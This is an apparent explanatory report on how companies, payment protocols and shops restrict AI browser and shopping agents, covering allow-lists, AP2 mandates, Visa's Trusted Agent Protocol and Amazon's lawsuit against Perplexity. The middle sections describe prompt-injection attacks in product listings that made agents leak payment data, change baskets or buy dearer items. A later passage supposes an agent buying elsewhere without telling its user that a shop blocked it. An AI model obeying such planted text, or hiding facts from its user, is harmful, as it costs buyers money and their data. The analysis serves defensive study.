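|---|---|
| Planted instructions take over the agent | Partly, since work sites also carry text from outsiders |
| The agent enters a password on a phishing site | Yes, if the site is off the list |
| The agent reasons badly and does the wrong thing | No |
| The agent makes an expensive wrong purchase | Only if the list leaves out the supplier |
| Staff have the agent complete their security training | Yes, if the list leaves out the training site |
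| Company data goes to the AI provider's cloud | Only for data on unlisted sites |

A ban covers every reported danger, but the company also gives up every task the agent could have done. The dangers are reported as scenarios without attack rates, so a particular company can't tell from them whether a ban is worth the lost work.

Gartner seems to have allowed for exceptions. Particle.news' summary, *Gartner Urges CISOs to Block AI Browsers Over Security Risks*, says companies could approve an AI browser after a rigorous risk assessment if they limited the agent's privileges and monitored it. AllMind AI's summary reports that Gartner thought the risks were unlikely to go away and expected cautious organisations to need long-term blocks. It also reports that security practitioners called blanket bans unsustainable and preferred to assess the AI service behind each browser.

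A ban on browser agents has also become harder to define. In late 2025 a company could refuse to install Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's Atlas. During 2026 Microsoft and Google added agents to the business versions of Edge and Chrome, which many offices already use, so a company that wants a ban now has to keep the browser and turn off the agent.

### Guidance from six national agencies

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It suggests that organisations consider other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including eliminating low-value processes, though it doesn't ask for a ban on agents. If nobody reads a weekly report, dropping it saves more work than having an agent produce it, and leaves no agent for attackers to target.

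For the tasks that remain, the agencies recommend starting with lower-risk ones and expanding gradually, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the guidance more strictly, saying that organisations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

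That would rule out some of the jobs Google promotes its agent for. Berschadski suggests that finance teams use it to log in to suppliers' billing platforms, download the invoices and reconcile them. Few companies would call that non-sensitive. But the research firm Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* points out that the agencies mainly had high-impact government systems and critical infrastructure in mind. An ordinary company could reasonably accept more risk.

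### What administrators can set

The makers' documentation describes quite different controls.

| Agent | Limits on sites | Limits on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Edge | Works only on sites the administrator lists | Needs the user's input to sign in, save or submit |
| Copilot Cowork | Follows the company's allow-lists and blocklists for Edge | Follows the company's view-only rules |
| Copilot Researcher | None; web search is either on or off | Searches and writes reports |
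| Gemini in Chrome | Has lists of allowed and blocked addresses | Asks before purchases and e-mails; data rules can block transfers |
| Perplexity Comet | Accepts allow-lists and blocklists for the whole browser | No separate setting described |

Edge comes closest to deny by default, because its agent stays unavailable until an administrator lists at least one site (Microsoft, *Configure browsing with Copilot*). The agent entered a limited preview in May 2026 (Microsoft, *New in Edge for Business*, 2026). Administrators can add their own sites or switch on Microsoft's ready-made list of common work sites. They can also give each group of staff a different list, so the payroll team's agent might reach only the payroll service while the marketing team's reaches dozens of sites.

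Employees can look up the permitted sites in their settings, which makes them more likely to notice a gap and report it. The list restricts only Copilot, so an employee can still open an unlisted site and do that step by hand. A gap then slows the job but needn't stop it. According to Morales in *Comet policies and controls*, Comet takes its site lists from the general settings of Chromium browsers. A site blocked that way would normally be closed to the employee as well.

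Microsoft says, however, that Edge checks only a site's origin and ignores the rest of the address. On SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal company pages, departments usually share one origin and have separate folders. An administrator therefore can't use the list to let an agent into marketing's folder but keep it out of personnel's, and must rely on the employee's own access rights to do that.

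Administrators can also allow every site with a single asterisk and then block a few, which turns the allow-list into a block list. Microsoft's documentation gives two rules for conflicts between the lists: the block list takes precedence, and the more specific entry takes precedence. If an administrator blocks `example.com` and allows `help.example.com`, the first rule keeps the agent out of the help pages and the second lets it in, so the administrator would need to test such an exception before relying on it.

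Microsoft's Copilot Cowork (not to be confused with Anthropic's agent of the same name) handles longer office tasks and can use the employee's own copy of Edge. This browser access is off until an administrator enables it. According to Microsoft, Cowork then follows whatever site rules the company applies to Edge, including view-only rules, and an audit log records each browser task. Under a view-only rule, an agent could check a supplier's delivery terms but not place an order. A company that has set no site rules for Edge doesn't get this protection.

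Researcher, the Copilot agent that compiles reports, combines an employee's work data with web pages found through Bing. Microsoft offers no way to allow or block particular sites, so an administrator who wants to block one has to turn off web search for the whole organisation. Researcher could also operate a computer until July 2026, when Microsoft moved that feature to Cowork, according to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

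*微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, reports that Microsoft is also previewing a separate Edge window for agents from other companies. In that window, the agents would follow the employer's existing identity, permission and security rules. An administrator could then apply one policy to several agents instead of learning each maker's settings.

### Rules that follow the data

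Chrome has comparable site lists. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* describes three settings for auto browse. One turns it on or off, and the other two list allowed and blocked addresses. The same help page says auto browse isn't available to managed users. That statement is probably out of date, because *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google's enterprise platforms* (Still and Berschadski, 2026) announced in April that administrators could turn auto browse on for eligible business customers in the US.

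Google also sells data loss prevention, software that inspects what leaves the browser and blocks sensitive material such as financial records. Berschadski says companies can apply its rules to an agent's actions as they do to an employee's. According to Still and Berschadski, Chrome can also read the sensitivity labels that staff put on Microsoft 365 documents and block an upload or restrict copying based on them.

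This resembles the labelling in SPIDES, but the employer writes the labels, so it doesn't depend on outside websites. A rule against uploading confidential files can protect a file whether or not the destination is on a list. But the rule depends on the software recognising the data. If an agent paraphrases a confidential contract, the software may find neither the label nor any phrase it was searching for.

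Google also gives the agent no more access than the employee has. This keeps a junior clerk's agent out of the board's papers, but it gives a finance director's agent access to almost everything an attacker might want. The agents of people with wide access need stricter limits, but inheriting access rights gives those agents the widest access. Separate site lists for each group, as in Edge, are one way to correct this.

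### Which office jobs fit on a list

Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes finance teams that combine forecasts from several workbooks and legal teams that check agreements against company policy. Most of the material for these jobs is already in the company's own accounts, so a list that keeps the agent off the open web would make it only slightly less useful for them.

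Collecting invoices involves more sites, but a company knows who its suppliers are. Suppose it has 40, and the list covers 95% of them. The agent can collect 38 invoices and leave two for a person. If the job counted as finished only when the agent had visited all 40 sites, and each site independently had a 95% chance of being listed, the chance of finishing would be 0.95^40, or about 13%. Many office jobs can be divided like this, so this calculation overstates what the employer loses. Reconciling the month's accounts would still have to wait for the last two invoices.

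Berschadski also suggests that recruiters use an agent to scan profiles on professional networking sites and create files in the company's applicant system. The agent needs only a few sites, which are easy to list, but candidates write the profiles. An attacker can apply for a job, or pretend to, and plant instructions where the agent is sure to read them. The safest list would let the agent read the networking sites and write only in the applicant system. The attacker could still get a flattering summary into their own file, but couldn't have the agent post other candidates' details on the networking sites.

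Microsoft says that Copilot in Edge doesn't use saved passwords or payment methods, and that it pauses for confirmation before sensitive actions. Pausing before a final save or submission works well for forms, because the employee can check the finished form. It is less useful for online documents that save every keystroke, since they have no final step.

### The trusted address that lapsed

All these lists need upkeep, as Salesforce found in September 2025. Its Agentforce service lets companies build agents that work with their customer records, and Salesforce kept a list of trusted web addresses for it. The security company Noma Security discovered that the registration of one domain on the list had lapsed, and bought the domain for about $5. Salesforce then took back the domain and stopped agents from sending data to addresses that weren't on the list.

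Stricter enforcement alone wouldn't have been enough. Even a perfectly enforced list permits an address whose registration has lapsed, because it identifies only the address and not the owner someone decided to trust.

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for deny by default relies on users complaining about missing entries, so it doesn't cover this kind of mistake. Nobody complains about a permitted site that nobody uses, so old entries build up.

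Longer lists make this worse. Suppose one listed domain in 200 lapses each year, independently of the others. The chance that a list of n domains has at least one lapse within a year is

1 − 0.995^n

This comes to 22% for 50 domains and 92% for 500. The rate is invented, and a large bank's domain is far less likely to lapse than one belonging to a small supplier or an old marketing campaign. But administrators add small, obscure sites to make an agent more useful, so better coverage requires more upkeep.

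An administrator could give each entry an expiry date, or use Cowork's audit log to help identify and remove any site that no agent has used for three months. Anyone who still needs a removed site will ask for it back, and the administrator can check who owns it before restoring it. This causes a few more interruptions, but people will report a site removed by mistake, whereas a site kept by mistake goes unnoticed.

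Removing a bad entry also takes time. Edge can take up to 90 minutes to download new settings. Google says changes to its Gemini settings usually take effect within minutes but can take 24 hours to reach everyone.

### Staff who use other tools

An employee who can't use an approved agent may use a private one. Still and Berschadski warn of "Shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval, but they work for a company that sells software to detect it. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a report that shows administrators how often staff visit 60 AI and business sites, and how often they transfer sensitive content there. Google chose the 60 sites in advance, so the report would miss a new or little-known agent. It would also miss anything an employee does on a personal laptop.

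Monitoring also works after the fact. Chrome's browsing history marks the pages that the agent opened, which helps an administrator reconstruct a leak but doesn't get the data back. Monitoring is better suited to finding out which sites people need. A company could start with low-risk tasks, as the agencies advise, let the agent work fairly freely, and build its allow-list from the records.

There is no reliable public count of how many companies ban browser agents, restrict them with lists or leave them open, and no good measurement of how many employees switch to unapproved tools after a ban. Microsoft and Google have not published completion rates for their workplace agents with and without a site list. The claim that bans backfire is plausible, but so far it is supported by argument rather than data.

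The argument does at least show what a company would need to know. Suppose a list stops a share b of attacks, and a share s of the employees who want an agent would ignore a ban and use an unrestricted one. If nobody evades the list, and the unapproved agents are as easy to attack as an approved agent without a list, a ban is the safer choice when

s < 1 − b

On MicroNet, the benchmark for SPIDES, a plain list of trusted sites would stop at least 20% of the attacks. If it stopped only 20%, a ban would be safer than the list unless more than 80% of those employees ignored the ban. That threshold falls as the list stops more attacks. If the list stopped 90%, the ban would be more dangerous once more than 10% ignored it. Unapproved agents are probably riskier than this assumes, because nobody at the company has configured or monitored them, and that would lower both thresholds.

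## Shopping agents: enrolled merchants and signed limits on spending

A shopping agent spends money, so its user has to limit where the money goes as well as which pages the agent reads. The user can restrict the agent to shops that have joined a programme, which works as an allow-list of merchants, or give it a mandate, a signed record of what it may buy and on what conditions. With a mandate, the agent can buy from a shop that nobody has approved, as long as the purchase meets the conditions.

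### Instant Checkout: buying from shops that have joined

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe tried enrolling merchants in September 2025. Their Instant Checkout feature let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT, and their Agentic Commerce Protocol set out how ChatGPT passed each order to the shop. Fortune (2025) reported that Etsy sellers in the US would join first, followed by more than a million merchants that use Shopify's online shop software.

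To join, a merchant applied to OpenAI, supplied a feed of its products and connected its order system to ChatGPT. When a user pressed the buy button, the shop received a payment token instead of a card number. The token worked only for that merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time, so a thief who copied it couldn't spend it elsewhere. A fake shop outside the programme couldn't get paid. But enrolling a marketplace such as Etsy lets in many sellers at once, and any of them can write a misleading listing.

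According to EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout*, only about 12 Shopify merchants ever went live, or roughly one in 80,000 of the million that Fortune mentioned. That count understates what people could buy, because a product from one shop can usually replace a similar one from another, and Walmart also took part. Search Engine Land's *Walmart* says the retailer offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025.

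Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports that OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March 2026. Two weeks later, Walmart executive Daniel Danker told WIRED that the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) was three times lower for products sold inside ChatGPT than for products that sent the user to Walmart's website. PPC Land also reported the comparison.

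This comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so the two groups of products may have differed, and people who click through to a shop may already have been keener to buy. It also covers sales and not fraud, so it can't show whether enrolment made buying safer. It's also unclear whether enrolment put buyers off. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) lists several reported difficulties, including signing up merchants, baskets with more than one item, loyalty schemes and keeping product data accurate.

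OpenAI said the first version lacked flexibility, and it now lets merchants use their own checkouts. Merchants still use the protocol to show products. The Keyword names seven large retailers that use it, including Target and Best Buy, and says the user then pays on the retailer's own site. Modern Retail (2026) reports that Etsy is building its own app inside ChatGPT because it wants more control over the buyer's experience. For most purchases, then, a person still has to buy the product after the agent finds it.

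### What an AP2 mandate contains

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) doesn't require shops to enrol in a programme, although users can still name the shops they trust. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases an agent makes while its user is away. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed that version in *Beyond the Mandate* and found no complete public deployment to test. The evidence on AP2 therefore comes from sample code and purpose-built test systems.

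The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol (AP2) relies instead on ordinary code that checks digital signatures, which show who approved a text and whether anyone has changed it since.

Of the two kinds of mandate, the Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys and the Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Either can be open, stating conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, or closed, authorising one exact purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the signing and checking as follows, where "wallet" means what AP2 calls the Credential Provider, the service that holds the user's card details.

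| Mandate | Who signs it | What it can restrict | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | The user | Merchants, items and quantities | The merchant |
| Open Payment | The user | Amount, payee, payment method and date; for repeat purchases, how often and the total budget | The wallet and, if involved, the card network |
| Closed Checkout | The user, or the agent if the user is away | One exact basket | The merchant |
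| Closed Payment | The user, or the agent if the user is away | One payment to one payee | The wallet, the card network and the merchant's payment processor |

The user approves mandates on what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, a screen that no language model controls. In one version, the company that provides the agent signs after the user has approved. If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it, much as Chrome's agent hands control to the user at the payment page. Open mandates matter when the agent buys without the user present.

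### Running shoes under $120

Suppose a user wants running shoes under $120 from any seller with free returns, and leaves the agent to find and buy a pair.

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. The user reads both on the trusted screen and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint.
2. The agent finds a $95 pair at a shop the user has never heard of. The shop signs its final offer, including the price.
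3. The agent signs the two closed mandates. Both contain a hash of the shop's offer, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the offer.
4. The wallet checks the Payment Mandates and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandates, takes the payment and sends the shoes. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The mandates can express only part of what the user asked for.

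| Part of the request | What the mandates can state | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Under $120 | A maximum of 11,999 cents | The wallet |
| Running shoes | A list of acceptable product codes | The seller |
| Any seller | Nothing; the user leaves out the lists of merchants and payees | Nobody |
| Free returns | Nothing, unless someone defines a new condition | The agent, by reading the shop's policy |

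The price limit is the strongest of these, because the wallet checks it independently of both the agent and the seller. It applies to the final payment, so a $115 pair with $8 delivery would fail. (AP2's definition asks for whole cents, but its own example gives a maximum of 100.50. A wallet that read 11,999 as dollars would approve some very expensive shoes.)

"Running shoes" is harder to put into a mandate. Product codes are often a shop's own stock codes, so the agent would have to find suitable shoes before the user signed. A pair it found later at a different shop would probably have a code that isn't on the list. The product list would then restrict the agent to a few known shops, even though the user said any seller would do. If the user leaves the list out, the mandate lets the agent buy anything under $120, including a gift card.

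Free returns are harder still. Anyone can define a new condition by specifying its format and how to check it, but AP2 requires a checker to treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. The agent could then buy only from shops whose software supports the free-returns condition, which is much like limiting it to shops that have joined a programme. Other shops can ask for the user to approve the basket directly, but that defeats the purpose of letting the agent shop alone.

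Otherwise the agent has to read the returns policy and judge for itself. The sample offer in AP2's documentation includes the words "30-day returns", which don't specify who pays the return postage.

### Fraud inside the limits

The mandates stop several kinds of fraud. If a planted review persuades the agent to buy $400 shoes, the wallet rejects the payment. A thief who copies the open mandates can't use them, because they work only with the agent's signing key. The shop can't raise the price after the agent has signed, because the hash would no longer match.

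AP2's checks are less certain to catch the purchase of a second, unwanted pair of shoes. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt. Wallets may refuse duplicates but don't have to, so the protection may depend on the ordinary code that controls the agent's signing key.

The conditions on items have a bigger weakness, because the merchant checks them and a dishonest merchant can skip the check. The wallet won't detect this, since the Payment Mandate lists the payee and the amount but not the goods. The agent's own software can check the basket before signing. If it doesn't, somebody may discover the mismatch only by comparing the two mandates in a dispute.

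AP2 doesn't stop a seller who meets every stated condition and cheats anyway. Such a seller could list the right product code, charge $95, send counterfeit shoes and ignore the returned parcel, and all the signatures would still be valid. The signed offer is useful evidence of what the seller promised, but it can't prove what they shipped. Enrolment has an advantage here because a fraudster has to get into the programme first, and the operator can remove them after complaints.

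According to AP2's documentation, its conditions keep the worst-case impact of a manipulated agent "strictly bounded". That fairly describes what one buyer can lose on one payment, provided the mandate includes a price limit. But a seller who cheats 1,000 buyers out of $95 each makes $95,000 without exceeding anyone's limit.

### How easily sellers can steer the agent

The first published attack on AP2 was a very small test of the protocol's earlier version. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) asked a shopping agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for outdoor basketball shoes. When one product description contained an instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials, but it never did so without the instruction. In a separate attack, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true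 rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

A larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), tested version 0.2 of AP2 by putting three kinds of text into product listings. It used Gemini Flash-Lite models, the default in AP2's sample agents.

| What the seller's text does | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to fetch another user's payment details | 50 | 90% |
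| Tells the agent to change the basket, a price or the payee | 50 | 56% |
| Falsely claims that the cheaper product is unavailable and a dearer one replaces it | 90 | 73.3% |

The researchers reworded the attacks over three rounds, using the same model each time, and the first two rates come from the last round. The first attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and the second's rose from 14% to 34% and then 56%. Google accepted the first attack as a bug of moderate severity. The agent looks up payment details before there is a basket, so no condition in a mandate can prevent that leak.

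The sample agent in these tests had no spending conditions, so Louck and colleagues took the successful attacks from a related test on 27 models and ran them through AP2's own checks. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 payments that the attack had redirected. A limit set at the advertised price rejected all 534 inflated prices, but it missed all 597 baskets with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed.

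The shoe purchase would get less protection than this. A user who accepts any seller has no list of payees, and a dishonest shop could raise a $95 price to $119 without exceeding the $120 limit.

The false claim about stock is the hardest of the three attacks to stop, because it contains no instruction for a filter or a well-trained model to reject. A listing might falsely describe the $70 shoes as discontinued by their maker and the $115 pair as their successor. The agent then picks a real product at its advertised price, and every check passes. Claims like this worked between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across 17 Google models. They worked 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which sometimes asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was really unavailable.

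Louck and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the strongest wording into the chat, the assistant rejected it all eight times. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page lacked the claim. A shopping agent gets nearly all its product information from pages it has fetched, so a filter that works only on pasted text gives it little protection.

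The proposed remedy is to ask the user whenever the agent chooses something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. This rule flagged all 68 baskets that false claims had corrupted. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the user hadn't named a budget, but none of the eight in which the user had.

But naming a budget turns the question off. With a limit of $120, a seller could move the agent from a $70 pair to a $119 pair without anyone asking the user. The most a buyer can overpay this way is

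spending limit − price of the cheapest suitable product

which is $50 here. Lowering the limit to $80 would cut that to $10, but the agent would then fail if the only pair in the user's size cost $85. A spending limit therefore involves the same exchange as an allow-list.

Agents can also choose badly when nobody attacks them. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents deal with sellers' agents. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying fast helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. A user might want the agent to compare at least five offers before buying, but AP2 has no condition for that.

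### When the limit itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the mandate records what the user wanted. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2, rated eight of them high, and built attacks that cover those eight. One attack gets the user to sign a limit that is too generous.

In their example, a user wants one camera for no more than $50. The agent includes a second model that compares each draft mandate with the request, but a software update has loosened the second model's rules. The merchant claims in its listing that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be known only at checkout. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no list of payees, and the second model does not flag either term. The user sees both terms on the trusted screen with the merchant's explanation, and signs. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera.

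The signatures are all valid, and the screen hid nothing. The attack depends on the user accepting a plausible explanation, which seems likely enough given how readily testers approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding experiment. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted screen show the exact maximum, point out any missing payee list and refuse a maximum above the user's own figure. The refusal is the best protection because it works even when the user isn't reading carefully, but it requires a figure from the user that the merchant's text can't change.

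### Reaching more shops

A mandate authorises a purchase but doesn't specify how the agent searches a shop's catalogue or places an order. AP2 leaves that to other protocols, in particular Google and Shopify's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). A shop that adopts UCP offers its catalogue and checkout in a common format, and any agent that supports the format can buy there. Connecting ten agents to 1,000 shops separately would take 10,000 integrations, but with a shared protocol each of the 1,010 participants would build only one.

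The UCP documentation specifies where each AP2 mandate goes in an order. The Checkout Mandate must contain the shop's complete signed offer, so the signature on the mandate also covers the shop's signature. This makes it hard for either side to deny the terms later.

A common format doesn't guarantee that shops will use it. The Agentic Commerce Protocol was also meant to spare shops and agents from building separate connections, but very few Shopify merchants sold through Instant Checkout. Shops can refuse agents they don't trust, even after adopting the protocol. A shop that doesn't support mandates can send the agent back to an ordinary checkout, where the user has to finish the purchase.

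UCP also doesn't guarantee that the shops it makes reachable are trustworthy. If UCP succeeds, agents will deal with many more sellers that their users know nothing about, and false claims about stock could appear in more places. Users can limit this risk by adding a list of merchants to the mandate, though how much less useful this makes the agent depends on the purchase. In one of AP2's own examples, an agent buys two concert tickets for up to $1,000 as soon as they go on sale. Usually only a few official sellers have such tickets, so listing them barely restricts the agent and keeps the money away from a fake ticket site. A list would restrict the agent far more if it were buying a kettle, which many shops sell.

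## Online shops: deciding which agents may enter

A user can let an agent buy from any shop, but the shop can still block it. Shops have long blocked automated visitors, such as programs that copy their prices or test stolen card numbers, and a shopping agent can look much like them. Payment companies now offer shops ready-made allow-lists of agents.

Refusals by shops add to the gaps in a user's own allow-list. If the user's list covers 90% of sites, 10% of sites refuse the agent, and all these exclusions are independent, the agent can finish at most 35% of five-site tasks. But shops that rely on the same list of agents will refuse the same ones, so an approved agent may get into almost every shop while an unknown one gets into almost none.

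### From a name to a signature

Websites have usually recognised software by the name it sends with each request and by its internet address. In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen point out that software can fake both. They work for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites.

In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed an alternative called Web Bot Auth. An agent's developer creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A program that copies the agent's name can't produce the signature.

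Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and announced it in October 2025 (Visa, 2025). The protocol uses Web Bot Auth's signatures and adds information a shop needs for a sale.

| What the shop learns | What the agent sends |
|---|---|
| Who sent the request | An identifier for the agent's public key, which Visa keeps in a directory |
| What the agent wants | A tag for browsing or for paying |
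| Where the signature is valid | The shop's domain and the page |
| When it is valid | A start time, an expiry time and a nonce (a code for one use only) |
| Who the customer is | If the customer consents, details such as an e-mail address or loyalty number |
| How the customer will pay | Optionally, payment data such as a reference to a card on file |

A change to a request breaks the signature only if it affects a part the signature covers, although Finextra's *Deep dive the role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* says that any change does. In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the signature covers the domain and the page's path, so it would expose a switch to another shop but not a changed quantity in an order form. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* mentions further signatures for the customer and payment data.

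### Getting onto the list

Shops, or companies such as Cloudflare that filter traffic for them, check agents' signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Digital Transactions reports that agents join the registry through Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for agents that shop on people's behalf. A shop that uses the registry relies on Visa's decision about which agents to approve, but Visa's getting-started page explains how to recognise an approved agent, not how Visa makes that decision.

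Mastercard's Agent Pay also builds on Web Bot Auth and distinguishes browsing from paying, but Mastercard has its own directory, so an agent that wants both companies' approval has to register twice. Mastercard also has shops test whether their systems reject purchases outside the limits of the customer's request, which is close to what a mandate does. American Express plans to use Web Bot Auth too.

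### Two agents at the kettle shop

Suppose a shop blocks most automated traffic but admits agents on Visa's list, and Cloudflare does the checking. An approved agent looking for a kettle would get in like this:

1. The agent requests the kettle's page. Cloudflare confirms that the request has a signature and reads the key identifier.
2. Cloudflare fetches the matching public key from Visa's directory, unless it already has a copy.
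3. It checks that the signature hasn't expired. The one in Lohe and Allen's sample lasts an hour.
4. It checks that nobody has used the nonce recently, so a thief who copied the request can't send it again.
5. It checks that the tag is one the protocol recognises, in this case the one for browsing.
6. It reconstructs the text the agent signed and verifies the signature with the public key.
7. The shop shows the kettle. To pay, the agent sends a new request with the payment tag, and Cloudflare repeats the checks.

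(Lohe and Allen's sample request has the general tag `web-bot-auth` where their own list of checks calls for the browsing tag. Taken literally, it would fail step 5.)

Suppose another customer uses an agent from a small developer that isn't on Visa's list. If the agent sends no signature, it fails the first check. If it signs with its own key, Cloudflare won't find that key in Visa's directory.

A shop could let a customer's agent browse kettles but require the customer to finish the purchase. If the shop blocks unknown software instead, the agent can't load the page. The customer may then get an error message, or the agent may buy a more expensive kettle elsewhere without mentioning that the first shop blocked it. But if the agent works inside the customer's own browser, the shop may not recognise it as an agent.

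Shops will find it easy to set strict rules about which agents may enter. Lohe and Allen said in October 2025 that Cloudflare would offer a ready-made rule to let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot filters.

### A valid signature on a bad order

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the guide to its sample code, says that a shop can use an agent's signature to verify that the agent "is legitimate and has the user's permission to act". The signature can show that the agent is legitimate, if that means Visa approved it, but is doubtful evidence of the user's permission, because the agent writes and signs the request itself.

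If a planted review gets an approved agent to order six kettles instead of one, the order still has a genuine signature, a fresh nonce and the right tag, so it passes every check. The signature proves who sent the request, but it can't show whether someone manipulated the agent. A shop that wants to know what the customer agreed to needs something the customer approved, such as a mandate.

Approving the developer isn't enough either. The false stock claims that Louck and colleagues tested worked on agents running models from Google and OpenAI, companies that would presumably be approved easily.

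The signature does show who is responsible for an agent. If an agent starts placing strange orders, the shop knows which developer to contact, and Visa could remove the key from its directory. Cloudflare keeps copies of keys it has already fetched, so a removal might not take effect immediately.

### How much fraud a shop can tolerate

Visa says that bot filters can mistakenly block legitimate purchases by agents, and that its protocol should reduce fraud and disputed charges. Neither its announcement nor its guide to the sample code gives a figure for any of these. The announcement says that AI-driven traffic to US retail sites grew by more than 4,700% in a year, but not how many of the visitors were agents trying to buy something, or how many the shops turned away.

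A shop would need such figures to decide whether to admit unknown agents. Suppose a kettle costs the shop $32 and sells for $40. An honest order earns $8, while an order with a stolen card loses $32 if the shop has to refund the payment. The shop breaks even when the fraudulent share of orders is

8 ÷ (8 + 32) = 20%

This equals the shop's profit margin. A shop that makes $50 on a $1,000 laptop breaks even at 5%, so it has much more reason to be strict. Fees for disputed payments would lower both thresholds. So would customers who would buy the product themselves if the shop blocked their agent, since the shop gains little by admitting those agents. The calculation also leaves out what the customer loses when a shop turns away an honest agent.

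### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to keep agents out. It reportedly asked Perplexity around late 2024 to stop using shopping agents on Amazon's site (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released its Comet browser. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025.

Amazon alleged that Comet's assistant broke Amazon's terms of service by entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon argued that this also broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

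Perplexity replied that only its users had accessed Amazon. It also argued that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that the assistant does far more than a browser and that Perplexity had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

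On 9 March 2026, the district court found that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had permitted it. The court issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon accounts and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

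On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Because all communication with Amazon goes through the user's computer, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

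The judges distinguished this from an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, whose own systems had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They considered its argument that the assistant might not pick the best price or product abstract, and its cybersecurity concerns didn't convince them. Their view of Amazon's evidence doesn't mean that browser agents are safe.

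The court considered two laws, at a preliminary stage, and left open claims under contract and other law, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". The court also said its answer could change for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the shop directly. An agent that runs in its maker's data centre is therefore at more legal risk than one on the user's laptop, although a planted review can mislead either.

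On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the accusation is about how Comet connects to Amazon, it challenges the fact the August ruling depended on. At that point no court had decided the contract claims or issued a final judgment on the hacking claims.

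### Blocking an agent without a court

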